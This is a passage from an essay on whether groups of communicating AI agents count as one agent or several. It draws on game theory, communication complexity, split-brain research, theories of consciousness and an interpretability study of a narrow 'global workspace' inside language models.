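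Qwen3 agents also got stuck in their own reasoning. An agent that had seen that 8 was too low and 9 too high might keep looking for a whole number in between, although the most likely explanation was that others had changed their guesses. Some agents recognized this but had no way to find out what the others had done. Riedl had to instruct agents in the prompt to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Much of this reasoning would have been unnecessary if the agents had seen all ten guesses.

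A court's unity is also narrow in that it covers only the questions put to a vote. Six votes make the court coherent about inadmissible evidence and forced confessions, because somebody had already worked out that these two questions settle the case. If a judge notices something else, such as a juror who knew the victim, the votes can't convey it. AI teams have the same problem when their relay messages have no place for a traveler's budget. A person can usually take an unexpected fact into account at once, while a group has to put it on the agenda first, which may take weeks.

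Strategic voting is another example, since a narrow channel makes it easier for members to hide what they think. The reply is therefore right that groups with narrow channels tend to be coherent about fewer things, for less of the time, and with more effort. But a group that is coherent despite its narrow channels may still be an agent.

### Part of agency, or a cause of it

Premise 3 needs bandwidth to be constitutive of being one agent, in the way that having three sides is part of what it is to be a triangle. If bandwidth were only a cause, a system could become one agent by other means and lack it, just as someone with a shaky hand can still draw a triangle with a ruler.

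We can test whether bandwidth determines the number of agents by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Copies of a model that prosecute and defend the same person stay two agents even if they exchange caches. The actor-critic system would make the same choices, and so remain one agent, if a single bit for the better action replaced its two predictions. So changing the bandwidth need not change the number of agents. Riedl's experiment changed how the groups coordinated without changing the channel, as we would expect if something other than bandwidth makes a group one agent.

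A fixed number of bits can't mark the line between one agent and several, because the amount of communication a group needs varies with the task. When members know different things and the right decision depends on all of them, they have to communicate some minimum amount, as the agents who each saw one coin toss had to share their results. One could therefore say that no group below this minimum is an agent, which is a better argument for a bandwidth threshold. But the minimum is a few bits for the judges, and it would be enormous for a group that had to catch a falling glass with one shared body.

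A defender of the bandwidth criterion could raise the standard and require a full agent to respond coherently to almost anything at short notice. Courts don't meet this standard, though people more or less do. Such an agent may well need wide channels in practice, but its coherent responses would still be what made it an agent. If a group of people had prepared so thoroughly that they could respond this way after exchanging only a few signals, it is hard to see what else they would need to count as one agent.

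Bandwidth therefore seems to be a cause of unified agency rather than part of it, at least on accounts that define agency by what a system does and how it forms its judgments. Premise 3, that nothing can be one agent without a wide channel, is too strong.

The case against requiring a shared code is weaker, because each of these groups relied on something its members had in common before they communicated. Six votes are enough for the judges only because all three already understand the questions the same way and accept the same law. Riedl's ten agents run on identical weights, and the actor couldn't use the critic's numbers if it didn't treat larger ones as better. But the judges can share a language and a body of law without being trained together or having matching brain activity.

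## Teams with one goal and limited communication

Game theorists have an exact way to study how much communication a group needs. They model a team with a shared goal as a single player with a bad memory, then calculate how much the team loses when its members can't share what they know.

### Two bridge partners as one forgetful player

In bridge, four people play in two partnerships. Each player sees their own 13 cards, and partners win or lose together. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, 1944) treats bridge as a game between two players, each made up of two people. The North-South player acts sometimes as North and sometimes as South. When it acts as South, it no longer knows North's cards, although it knew them a moment earlier. For this reason, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Drawing room game* describes bridge as a game "without complete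 memory".

Bridge partners can communicate only through their calls in the auction before play. There are 38 possible calls, so one call carries at most 5.2 bits. After a player looks at their own cards, their partner could still hold any of about 8.1 billion hands, which takes about 33 bits to specify. Good partners agree beforehand what each call means, and use their few bits to describe the features that matter, such as a long suit.

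Game theorists write a game as a tree in which each node is a point where a player must act and each branch is an action. An information set is a group of nodes that the player can't tell apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of perfect recall, which requires all nodes in an information set to follow the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. A player who doesn't meet this condition has imperfect recall.

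We can turn a team into one player by assigning every member's nodes to a single player and leaving the information sets unchanged. South's information sets still don't distinguish between North's possible hands, so the merged player has imperfect recall. Every plan for the team is also a plan for this player, with the same payoff. We can also split a single player into a team, as the mathematician Harold Kuhn did in 1953 when he imagined a separate agent for each of the player's information sets.

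Forgetting can hurt even when there are no facts to share. Tewolde and colleagues describe a soccer player who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the earlier choice. She can score only if the two choices agree. If she always picks left, the goalkeeper will learn to jump that way. If she picks at random each time, her choices conflict half the time. She could solve this by tossing one coin beforehand and following it both times, but she would have to remember the result. Two teammates making one choice each would also need a shared random bit, and they could get it before the game without sending any messages during it.

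### When a team reduces to a single agent

Many teams act repeatedly in a changing world. The standard model for one agent in this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action and gets a reward, the world moves to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent makes an observation that may reveal only part of that state. The decentralized version, the Dec-POMDP, has several agents that share one reward but make their own observations and pick their own actions.

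POMDP: next action = policy(all observations so far)

Dec-POMDP: next action of agent i = policy_i(agent i's own observations so far)

If the agents can tell each other everything they have just observed before each action, without penalty, delay or error, the team's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP, as Pynadath and Tambe (2011) prove in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. They show that sharing all observations is at least as good as any other way of communicating, including silence and lies, because an agent that knows all the observations can reconstruct any message the others would have sent and act on it. All members then know the same history, so one policy can choose all their actions, as it would for a single agent that made all the observations and took all the actions.

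This gives an upper limit on the bandwidth a team needs. If an agent has 1,000 possible observations, ten bits per step are enough to report which one it made. If it observes a web page of 5,000 tokens, at up to 18 bits each, it may need 90,000 bits.

Without free communication, finding the best plan is much harder in the worst case. Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. A computer can solve a problem in P in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, and it can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP that quickly. PSPACE sets the same kind of limit on memory, and for NEXP even checking a solution may take exponentially long. The table combines results by Pynadath and Tambe with those in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein,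 Givan and colleagues. It covers teams of two or more agents and tasks with fewer steps than the world has states. Each problem is among the hardest in its class.

| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P |
| The agents see the whole state only between them | NEXP | P |
| Even together, the agents see only part of the state | NEXP | PSPACE |
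| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP |

Communication makes no difference in the top and bottom rows, because the agents have nothing to tell each other, but it matters a lot in the middle rows. P is provably smaller than NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Most experts expect PSPACE to be smaller than NEXP too, but no one has proved it.

Planning for a team is harder when its members can't communicate. Suppose two agents each see one of two signals and pick one of two actions, three times in a row. An agent's own signals can form 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, so it has 2^14 = 16,384 possible policies, and the pair has about 268 million. With free communication, a planner can work backward from the last step and choose the best pair of actions separately for each of the 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 joint histories. Without communication this doesn't work, because one agent's best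 action depends on what the other will do after signals the first can't see.

Bernstein and colleagues prove the NEXP result with a puzzle about tiling a huge board. The environment gives each of two agents a random position, and each has to name a tile for it. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board, agreed on in advance.

Finding the best strategy becomes similarly harder when a single player is forgetful. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is NP-hard for a player with imperfect recall, although there are fast methods for a player with perfect recall. The class is lower than NEXP partly because a game tree lists every possible course of events, which makes the description much longer. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization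 and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives fast methods for some forgetful players, in a restricted class of games and strategies inspired by bridge bidding.

These results are about how hard it is to find the best plan, and one planner could find it before the agents separate. They don't show how much a team loses without communication, and that loss may be large or zero.

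### Two coins

Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin that the other can't see. Each then has to say whether the two coins match, and they win only if both are right.

Without messages, Ann and Ben can't win more than half the time. Ann's answer can depend on her own coin and on anything they agreed beforehand, including shared random numbers, but not on Ben's coin. Ben's coin is therefore equally likely to make her answer right or wrong, so she is right exactly half the time, and the pair can't win more often than she is right.

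| What they do | Chance of winning |
| :- | :- |
| Each guesses at random | 25% |
| Both always say "same" | 50% |
| Ann tells Ben her coin, but Ben tells Ann nothing | 50% |
| Each tells the other their coin | 100% |

One bit each way is enough to win every time, as a single agent who saw both coins would, so more bandwidth can't improve on this. Bandwidth in only one direction doesn't help at all, because however many bits Ann sends Ben, she is still right only half the time.

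The one-way case also shows a limit of the comparison with memory. As a game for one forgetful player, the task is to look at one coin, answer, forget it, look at the other coin and answer again. If we restore the player's memory, the second answer will always be right, but the player still has to give the first answer before seeing the other coin. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures the effect of forgetting as the ratio of a player's payoff with perfect recall to the payoff without it. In the coin game the ratio is 1, so memory does not raise the payoff. If only the second answer counted, the ratio would be 2. To win every time, the player would have to see both coins before giving any answer. Messages in both directions let a team do the equivalent.

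The improvement can be gradual. For example, if each message is wrong 11% of the time and both partners trust the message they receive, they win with probability 0.89 × 0.89, or about 79%.

Now suppose Ann and Ben each toss 1,000 coins. A single agent could answer any question about all 2,000 tosses, but the number of bits Ann and Ben must exchange depends on the question. For each question, the table gives a total number of bits that is enough for both of them to know the answer.

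| Question | Bits |
| :- | :- |
| Did Ann's first coin land heads? | 1 |
| Is the total number of heads odd? | 2 |
| How many heads are there in total? | 20 |
| Are the two sequences identical? (wrong at most once in a million times) | 21 |
| Are the two sequences identical? (never wrong) | 1,001 |
| What are all 2,000 results? | 2,000 |

Ann and Ben can compare their sequences with 21 bits if they agree beforehand on 20 random selections of positions. For each selection, Ann uses one bit to tell Ben whether she has an odd number of heads there. Ben checks her answers against his own sequence and uses one bit to tell her the result. If the sequences differ, each selection has a one-half chance of revealing it, so all 20 fail to reveal it about once in a million times.

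Ann and Ben need to exchange at least 1,000 bits if they must never be wrong about whether their sequences are identical. With fewer bits, there are more possible sequences than possible conversations, so some two different sequences, x and y, must produce the same conversation whether both partners have x or both have y. If Ann has x and Ben has y, neither can tell that the other's sequence is different, so the conversation goes the same way again and both wrongly say that the sequences are identical.

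With a 30-bit channel, Ann and Ben would therefore be as good as one agent at counting heads but far worse than one at reporting every toss. So the bandwidth a team needs to match one agent depends on the task, what the members agreed beforehand, and how many errors are acceptable. Experiments with relay messages between language models are consistent with this, as a short message was sometimes enough and sometimes left out the one item that mattered.

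Measuring a team's bandwidth is harder when its members can also communicate by acting. In a well-known counterexample published by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen in 1968, one controller knows exactly where an object is and can move it, but is penalized for doing so. A second controller sees the new position only through random noise and has to estimate it. In similar problems with one controller that remembers everything, the best rule is always linear, meaning that each action is a fixed multiple of what the controller observes, plus a constant. Witsenhausen showed that his two controllers can do better with a nonlinear rule, in which the first moves the object to one of a few widely spaced positions so that the second can tell them apart despite the noise. The movement then works as a message, although the team has no separate channel for messages.

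### One agent with many nodes, or several agents with one goal

If a team and a forgetful player have the same tree, plans and payoffs, the designer of an AI system can describe it as either one. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that where one AI agent ends and another begins is partly a design decision. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars from one manufacturer. The cars get the same software updates, based partly on each other's data, so in many ways they are parts of one larger system. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private, which makes it natural to think of each car as having its own AI.

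Conitzer writes that when two nodes of a system share no information, or when one node loses its memory before it starts to work for a new user, "we may conceive of this as resulting in multiple agents". By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues, in their paper on single-player games, say it can still be useful to consider many copies that run on the same source code as a single agent, even though each has different information.

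If we treat the copies as one forgetful agent, that agent can do better by choosing at random, which an agent that plays alone and remembers everything never strictly needs to do. Suppose a company recommends content on many phones to find out what people like, and the phones can't contact one another during the day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the company learns very little. It learns more if each copy chooses at random.

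Conitzer adds that the boundaries between agents may differ from one aspect to another. Cars could share all their data and still make selfish decisions, or make unselfish decisions without sharing data. Cars that share only their data are a single agent with respect to knowledge but remain separate agents with respect to goals. The argument from integration cannot account for this because it gives one answer for the whole system.

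### Playing like one agent and being one

One objection is that a team can play like one agent without being one. If two strangers win the coin game by each sending the other one bit, they act exactly as one person who saw both coins would, but they are still two people.

The objection is sound because the equivalence takes the goal for granted. Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents who share one goal and have no private ones. Real partners usually want other things as well. If Ann wants the prize and Ben wants Ann to invite him back, they will play the same way until somebody offers Ben money to lose. This is why accounts that count agents by prediction also include a test of what a group does when its members' payoffs change. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses who should be liable for what AI agents do, counts them by their coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It also warns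 that two running copies might behave alike while pursuing different goals.

The soccer player who forgets her first choice is still one person, although the mathematics would describe two teammates in the same way. If losing information between two moments doesn't split a person, it's not clear why a lack of information between two nodes should be enough to split an AI system.

Neither objection supports the view that bandwidth separates one agent from several. Ann and Ben would still be two agents if they could exchange everything they saw, like the copies that prosecute and defend the same person. This has more to do with their separate lives and aims outside the game than with how much they can communicate. Two subagents that exist only for one task may have nothing comparable. In that case, whether they are one forgetful agent or two cooperating ones may be little more than a question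 of which description is more useful.

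## What brains and imagined minds show about wide channels

If two subagents can count equally well as one forgetful agent or two cooperating ones, we can learn little from bandwidth about how many *agents* there are. Bandwidth might still determine how many *subjects* there are, meaning things that have their own experiences. A healthy brain has very wide internal connections and seems to have a single stream of experience. A defender of the integration argument could therefore give up the claim about agents and hold that only a widely connected system is one subject.

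The number of agents and the number of subjects can differ. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates awareness, which is having information available for thought and action, from experience, which is what it feels like to be someone. He thinks a group agent can plainly have awareness. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence, and a university that closes for vacation will still "wake up" for a scandal. This doesn't settle whether a university feels anything. A three-judge court, for example, could be one agent that contains three subjects and is not a subject itself.

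### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibers that links the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing these "split-brain" patients in the 1960s. In a typical test, the patient stares at a dot while a picture flashes to the left of it, so only the right hemisphere receives the picture. The patient says that nothing appeared, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. But the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out the matching object by touch.

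In a famous case, one patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand a picture of a shovel. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere didn't know about the snow and made up a reason for the left hand's choice.

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anyone else. They cook, hold conversations and keep appointments, and their hemispheres seldom work against each other. Cutting the widest channel in the brain stops each hemisphere from using much of what the other sees, but the person still pursues one set of goals. The hemispheres still share connections deeper in the brain, a body, a past and whatever each can learn from the other's actions.

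The brain's hemispheres may need only a small part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers connecting them, to work together. In 2025, a group led by Michael Miller and Lukas Volz published brain scans of people who had had surgery to cut it. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less synchronized than normal. Where surgeons had left about a centimeter of fibers at the back, synchronization was close to normal. Such patients are rare, and synchronized activity doesn't show which thoughts or perceptions pass between the hemispheres.

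Philosophers disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number fits, because the two hemispheres respond too independently in tests to be one mind, but the patient is too unified the rest of the time to be two. Tim Bayne thinks the patient has one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as attention moves. Later evidence has kept the dispute open. In 2017, Yaïr Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, by speech or with either hand, whether something had appeared in any part of their visual field and where it was, but who couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides.

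Elizabeth Schechter thinks a split-brain patient is two thinkers but one person. In The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she calls the thinkers L and R, after the hemispheres. L does nearly all the talking, and it says "I" about whatever either of them has done. It may say "I didn't mean to do that", but it never says that somebody else did it. Schechter attributes this to their shared body. People usually tell themselves apart from others because they feel and directly move only one body. L and R feel and move the same one, so neither can distinguish itself from the other in this way. R can't be embarrassed in front of L any more than in front of its own left hand. Schechter holds that being a person requires the ability to see oneself as the object of other people's thoughts, and L and R can't see themselves as objects of each other's thoughts.

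If Schechter is right, cutting a wide channel can change the number of thinkers without changing the number of persons. The change in the number of thinkers gives some support to a bandwidth criterion. But on this account the two thinkers make up one person because neither knows which of them did what, and a wider channel wouldn't explain that. Schechter also mentions patients with partial damage to the bundle who seem to be aware of conflicting intentions to act. Their remaining connection may let them notice a division that a complete cut would hide.

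### Integrated information

One theory does build something like bandwidth into the definition of consciousness. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. List explains a simplified version of its measure, Φ (phi). Take a system of on-off switches and divide it into two groups, A and B. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and ask how uncertain A's next state is:

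EI(B→A) = uncertainty, in bits, about A's next state when we know A's present state and B's is random

EI(A→B) is the same measure with the groups reversed. To find Φ, one adds the two numbers for every possible division and divides each sum by the size of the smaller group. Φ is the undivided sum, EI(B→A) + EI(A→B), for the division with the lowest result, where the two groups affect each other least for their size.

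If each switch depends only on itself, Φ is zero. Suppose instead that four switches form a ring, and each takes over the state of the one before it. If the ring is cut into two neighboring pairs, one bit crosses in each direction, for a sum of 2 bits, and dividing by 2 gives 1. Every other kind of division gives 2, so the cut into neighboring pairs has the lowest result, and Φ is its sum before dividing, 2 bits. Φ is also 2 bits for a ring of a million switches, because cutting that ring in half still breaks only two links.

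A narrow channel between the parts of a system strictly limits its Φ. Suppose two equally large halves each send the other at most ten bits per step. Each half's next state can depend on the other only through those ten bits, so Φ can't be more than 20, however much goes on inside each half. On this theory, a narrow channel would keep a team from being much of a subject.

List uses the theory for a tentative argument that group agents have little or no experience. Firms and states consist of fairly self-contained units. Their boards would still work tolerably well if some members voted at random, so the rest can't depend much on those members. Most of a group's information processing also happens inside its members' heads. He therefore expects Φ to be far lower in a corporation than in a mouse. Under the theory's "exclusion postulate", only the level of a nested system with the highest Φ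 is conscious. Each employee presumably has a higher Φ than the firm, so the firm would have no experience at all.

Schwitzgebel suggested that the United States might well be conscious if materialism is true. Kramer sets out the reasoning in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. Materialists think that rabbits are conscious and that intelligent aliens with quite different bodies could be, so consciousness must depend on how matter is organized. If an alien's organs could separate and keep exchanging the same signals, the gaps between them shouldn't affect whether it is conscious. It is then hard to see why gaps between citizens should. List replies that Schwitzgebel relies on an informal notion of integration, and that the United States would score low on Φ.

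Kramer defends the possibility of conscious groups and objects in particular to the exclusion postulate. He repeats an example from Ned Block in which a tiny conscious creature replaces one of your neurons. Under the postulate, either you or the creature would suddenly stop being conscious, depending on which of you integrated more information, which seems absurd.

The evidence for the theory comes mostly from brains. When researchers stimulate the cortex of an awake person with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and complex. In dreamless sleep or under anesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. These findings make it plausible that consciousness requires integration, but they don't show that integration is enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a number-crunching system with a very high Φ that hardly anyone would call conscious. List's argument needs only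 the weaker claim that a high Φ is necessary.

Integrated information theory is hard to use for drawing the line between one model and a team. Systems in which each layer feeds the next with no return connections have low or zero Φ, and a single pass through a transformer has this structure. The theory also applies to physical parts, so Φ would be measured on the chips and not the residual stream. The theory might well imply that neither the model nor the team is a subject.

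### A mind with 201 bodies

The number of subjects having experiences may also not be a whole number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, develop an example based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. In their example, a computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface, organized in ten platoons of 20. They assume that computers can be conscious and that a mind's boundaries depend on how information flows.

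If the robots only relay camera and microphone signals, there is one mind with many sense organs. If Aleph only relays messages between thinking robots, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange thin signals that each has to interpret, there are 201. If the signals are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where a computation takes place, there is one mind again. The "ancillary mind" lies between the last two cases.

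Suppose Platoon A looks at a field of flowers. Sixteen robots judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph might adopt the majority view of 50%, or take a weighted average:

50% × 16/20 + 70% × 4/20 = 54%

Aleph sends its estimate back, and the four dissenters might accept it, ignore it or settle on something in between, such as 60%. Actions work similarly. A robot follows the stronger plan, whether the plan is its own or Aleph's. If its own plan to pick one flower has strength 3.4 and Aleph's plan to pick another has strength 2.6, the robot picks the first.

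Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that if the connection has the right intermediate strength, this is neither determinately 201 minds that talk to one another nor determinately one mind with 201 parts. In that case there is certainly at least one mind, but no definite number of minds. When Aleph checks what a robot believes about the flowers, there may be no fact about whether Aleph is examining its own mind or asking someone else.

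Agents could be easier to count than subjects. If every conflict between plans is resolved by comparing strengths, and all the robots then act on the result, the system may pursue one coherent set of goals even though nobody can say how many subjects it contains.

### Widening the channel step by step

The same questions arise for two people. Suppose Vera and Omar own a house together. She wants to sell it and he doesn't. They live in different cities, and engineers improve the communication link between them in stages.

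| Stage | What passes between them | Can each tell whose thoughts are whose? | Who decides about the house? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Letters | Yes | Each decides separately |
| 2 | Constant speech | Yes | Each decides separately |
| 3 | Everything either of them sees and hears, tagged with its source | Yes | Each decides separately, on the same evidence |
| 4 | All their memories as well, also tagged | Yes | Each decides separately, and it is hard to bluff |
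| 5 | Also the strength of each wish, and both bodies act on the stronger one | Yes | A single procedure |
| 6 | The same, without the tags | No | A single procedure |
| 7 | So much that it is arbitrary which brain does which work | No | One thinker, or nearly |

Between the second and fourth stages, bandwidth rises from the tens of bits per second that speech carries to the millions that two people's sight and hearing would take. Yet Vera and Omar still want different things and can act on them, like the copies that prosecute and defend the same person. The fifth stage adds only a few bits per decision, but it makes them act as one about the house. The sixth sends less information than the fifth because it removes the tags, and without them neither person can tell self from other, an ability on which Schechter's account depends. So neither count simply follows the number of bits.

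The engineers could also introduce each stage gradually, sending one more pixel of Omar's view at a time, or removing one tag in a thousand, then two. It is hard to believe that a single pixel would turn two subjects into one.

### Could unity appear at a sudden threshold?

Some continuous changes have abrupt effects. Water cools gradually and then freezes at 0°C, and a beam bends under a growing load until it snaps. Minds might similarly merge all at once when their connection becomes strong enough. A line based on bandwidth would then have the kind of natural threshold that Simon found in chemistry.

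Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that the number of minds in a system could change at a sharp transition, but they see no reason to expect it. A system would have to start working in a substantially different way exactly where the number of minds changes, and this would have to be true of every way of building such a system. Even then, changes without any borderline cases seem to be rare in large objects. Their reply still allows for sharp transitions in particular systems, but finding one would take an experiment.

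Others think there must always be a definite number of subjects, even if everything else about the system changes gradually. On their view, either there is something it is like to be Vera or there isn't, and the number of subjects for whom there is something it is like can't be indeterminate. Bayne's work on the unity of consciousness fits this view. At a concert, you hear the music, taste your beer and see the band in one overall experience, and your friend has another. The number of such overall experiences should always be a whole number.

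Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that two systems could then differ by one bit of connection and behave almost identically, even though one had 201 streams of experience and the other had one. Nobody inside would notice or report the split.

They also describe a case of overlap in which two robots do most of their thinking in a box that hovers between them. Each robot also has a little private circuitry, and one private experience in addition to those that arise in the box. If the robots share the very same experiences, then an experience can belong to two subjects at once, which contradicts the usual picture of separate streams. If each robot has its own copy, one process in the box produces every experience twice. In a larger version, 200 robots each have 999,999 experiences from the box and one private experience, such as a faint shape at the edge of vision. If switching off the private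 experiences leaves a single subject, someone could change the number of subjects from 200 to one and back while changing almost nothing about the experience. If it leaves 200 subjects, nothing in their experience distinguishes them, because they all have exactly the same one.

Someone committed to the view that subjects are countable can accept one of these odd results. The argument also assumes that connection determines where one mind ends and another begins, and someone who counts subjects by bodies would reject that assumption. But neither outcome supports drawing the line by bandwidth. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, there is no sharp line, and if their opponents are right, the line could lie where no measurement of the channel would reveal it.

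Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the right number of minds may be neither one nor two in some real cases. They mention split-brain patients and the Hogan twins, two sisters joined at the head whose brains are connected.

### A small channel that every part reads

A brain could also become unified without a wide connection between all its parts. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialized processors, for tasks such as recognizing faces or keeping one's balance, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. At any moment, the brain selects a small amount of information and broadcasts it to all of them, so they can combine their abilities on a new problem. On this theory, information is conscious when it enters the shared workspace.

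*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signatures of the global workspace in the brain. One is "ignition". When an image is just strong enough for someone to notice, activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain after about 250 milliseconds and sustains itself. A slightly weaker image causes a wave of activity that quickly dies away. The other is limited capacity, which is why people who concentrate on one thing can fail to see somebody in a gorilla suit walk past.

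In this picture, the channel that unifies the brain is narrow, and it matters that every part has access to it. List points out that the theory in principle allows group consciousness, since a group would need only a workspace that collects and redistributes information in the right way. He doubts that such a group would have experiences, because the theory doesn't explain why broadcast information should feel like anything. Dehaene and Naccache think this apparent problem will dissolve once we understand the processing well enough.

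### A workspace in language models

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a similar structure in the company's own Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the residual stream that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the stream would alter the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. Combining the result with the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction per token:

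direction for a token at layer l = (the token's row in the output matrix) × (average effect of layer l on the final layer)

A vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider" at some point, even if it never does. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

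The researchers had chosen these directions only because they affect what the model says, but the directions also carried its silent reasoning. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

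One vector could also serve many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly active.

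In each layer, the J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream's vectors. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space, the inside part held about 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

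The rest seems to handle routine work. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for an author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Deleting the ten most active directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, hardly affected scores on tests of grammar or sentiment but cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, so written text can evidently do part of the workspace's job.

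The workspace also held little at once. As the model went through a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any moment across the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. Words from one category could all be present together, apparently because the model was representing the category.

This channel is narrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying which 25 directions are active takes about 330 bits, plus some for their strengths, whereas a stream of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 raw bits. Twenty tokens of text can carry about 330 bits, and an agent could easily post that many tokens to a shared board.

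These few directions differ from others in how many parts of the model use them. The feed-forward blocks amplified them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small set of attention heads carried them from one token position to others. In a test where researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked what it noticed, switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't lower the rate.

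The comparison with the brain has limits. Gurnee and colleagues didn't find clearly separate specialized processors, and the broadcast runs forward through the layers without the feedback loops found in the brain. Their method detects only concepts that a single token can name, and they couldn't interpret some of its readings. They did find something like ignition. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model the vectors switched sharply to one country or the other. This threshold applies to what enters the workspace and isn't evidence that the number of subjects changes abruptly.

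Dehaene and Naccache consider the finding a landmark but note that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, and their questions led to some of the experiments. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests on Claude models, although the same method works on open models.

The results count against the idea that a model is coherent because its parts are all widely connected. The information its reasoning and reports share passes through a small part of the stream. But this narrow channel lies inside a wide one, and the experiments don't show that it would work as well between separately running models. Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tests hint that it might, since groups of agents did far better once each agent's first message included all its facts. The messages were short, and every member read them all.

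If a shared workspace makes one mind, we might be able to count minds by counting workspaces. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. Such a model would be a better test than cutting the bandwidth between two agents, because researchers could read what each workspace contained and check which one the model acted on. But if some layers read both workspaces, the count would be as uncertain as it is for Aleph and the robots.

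## AI systems that fall between one agent and several

Engineers already run systems that resemble a single transformer in some ways and a team in others. Some systems spread one model over several machines, and others let several copies of a model write to one memory. Even an ordinary agent on a long task may lose most of what it has read and continue from its own notes. In such cases, the number of agents we count can depend on whether we go by shared state, bandwidth, shared code, joint training or a common goal. This helps show which of these criteria we rely on when we count agents.

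### One model on two machines

When a large model needs more memory than one machine has, engineers put different layers on different machines and send the vectors that pass between the machines over a network. Suppose one machine holds the first 18 layers of gpt-oss-120b and another holds the last 18. For every token, the first machine sends the second a vector of 2,880 numbers, or 46,080 bits at 16 bits each. Sending it takes about 46 microseconds on a one-gigabit-per-second link. The second machine finishes the computation, draws a token and sends it back, and the first machine starts the next step.

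The token that comes back carries at most 17.6 bits. This limit comes from the design of a standard transformer, not from the network. Information moves only upward through the layers, so the upper half's results reach the lower half only through the token that the software adds to the text. The upward channel is about 2,600 times as wide as text, while the downward channel is only as wide as text. Premise 1 of the integration argument, which gives the parts of one model a wide channel, is therefore true of the two halves only in the upward direction. Anyone who relies on this premise has to explain why a wide channel in one direction is enough, since it didn't help Ann and Ben in the coin game.

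If the link between the machines running a model were a thousand times slower, the model would still write the same text, only later. This is a good reason to measure bandwidth in bits per step rather than bits per second, because a per-second measure could count one agent as two just because the connection was slow.

Liu's Edge LLM Handover describes a system that moves a whole conversation between machines when a phone user leaves the range of the base station running the model and enters the range of another. The system sends the new station part of the KV cache and has it recompute the rest from the text, choosing the split that minimizes delay. The developers tested this only in simulation. Still, an agent could reach a new machine partly as cached vectors and partly as text, and the mix shouldn't affect the number of agents any more than rebuilding a cache between turns does.

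### Experts that work on only some tokens

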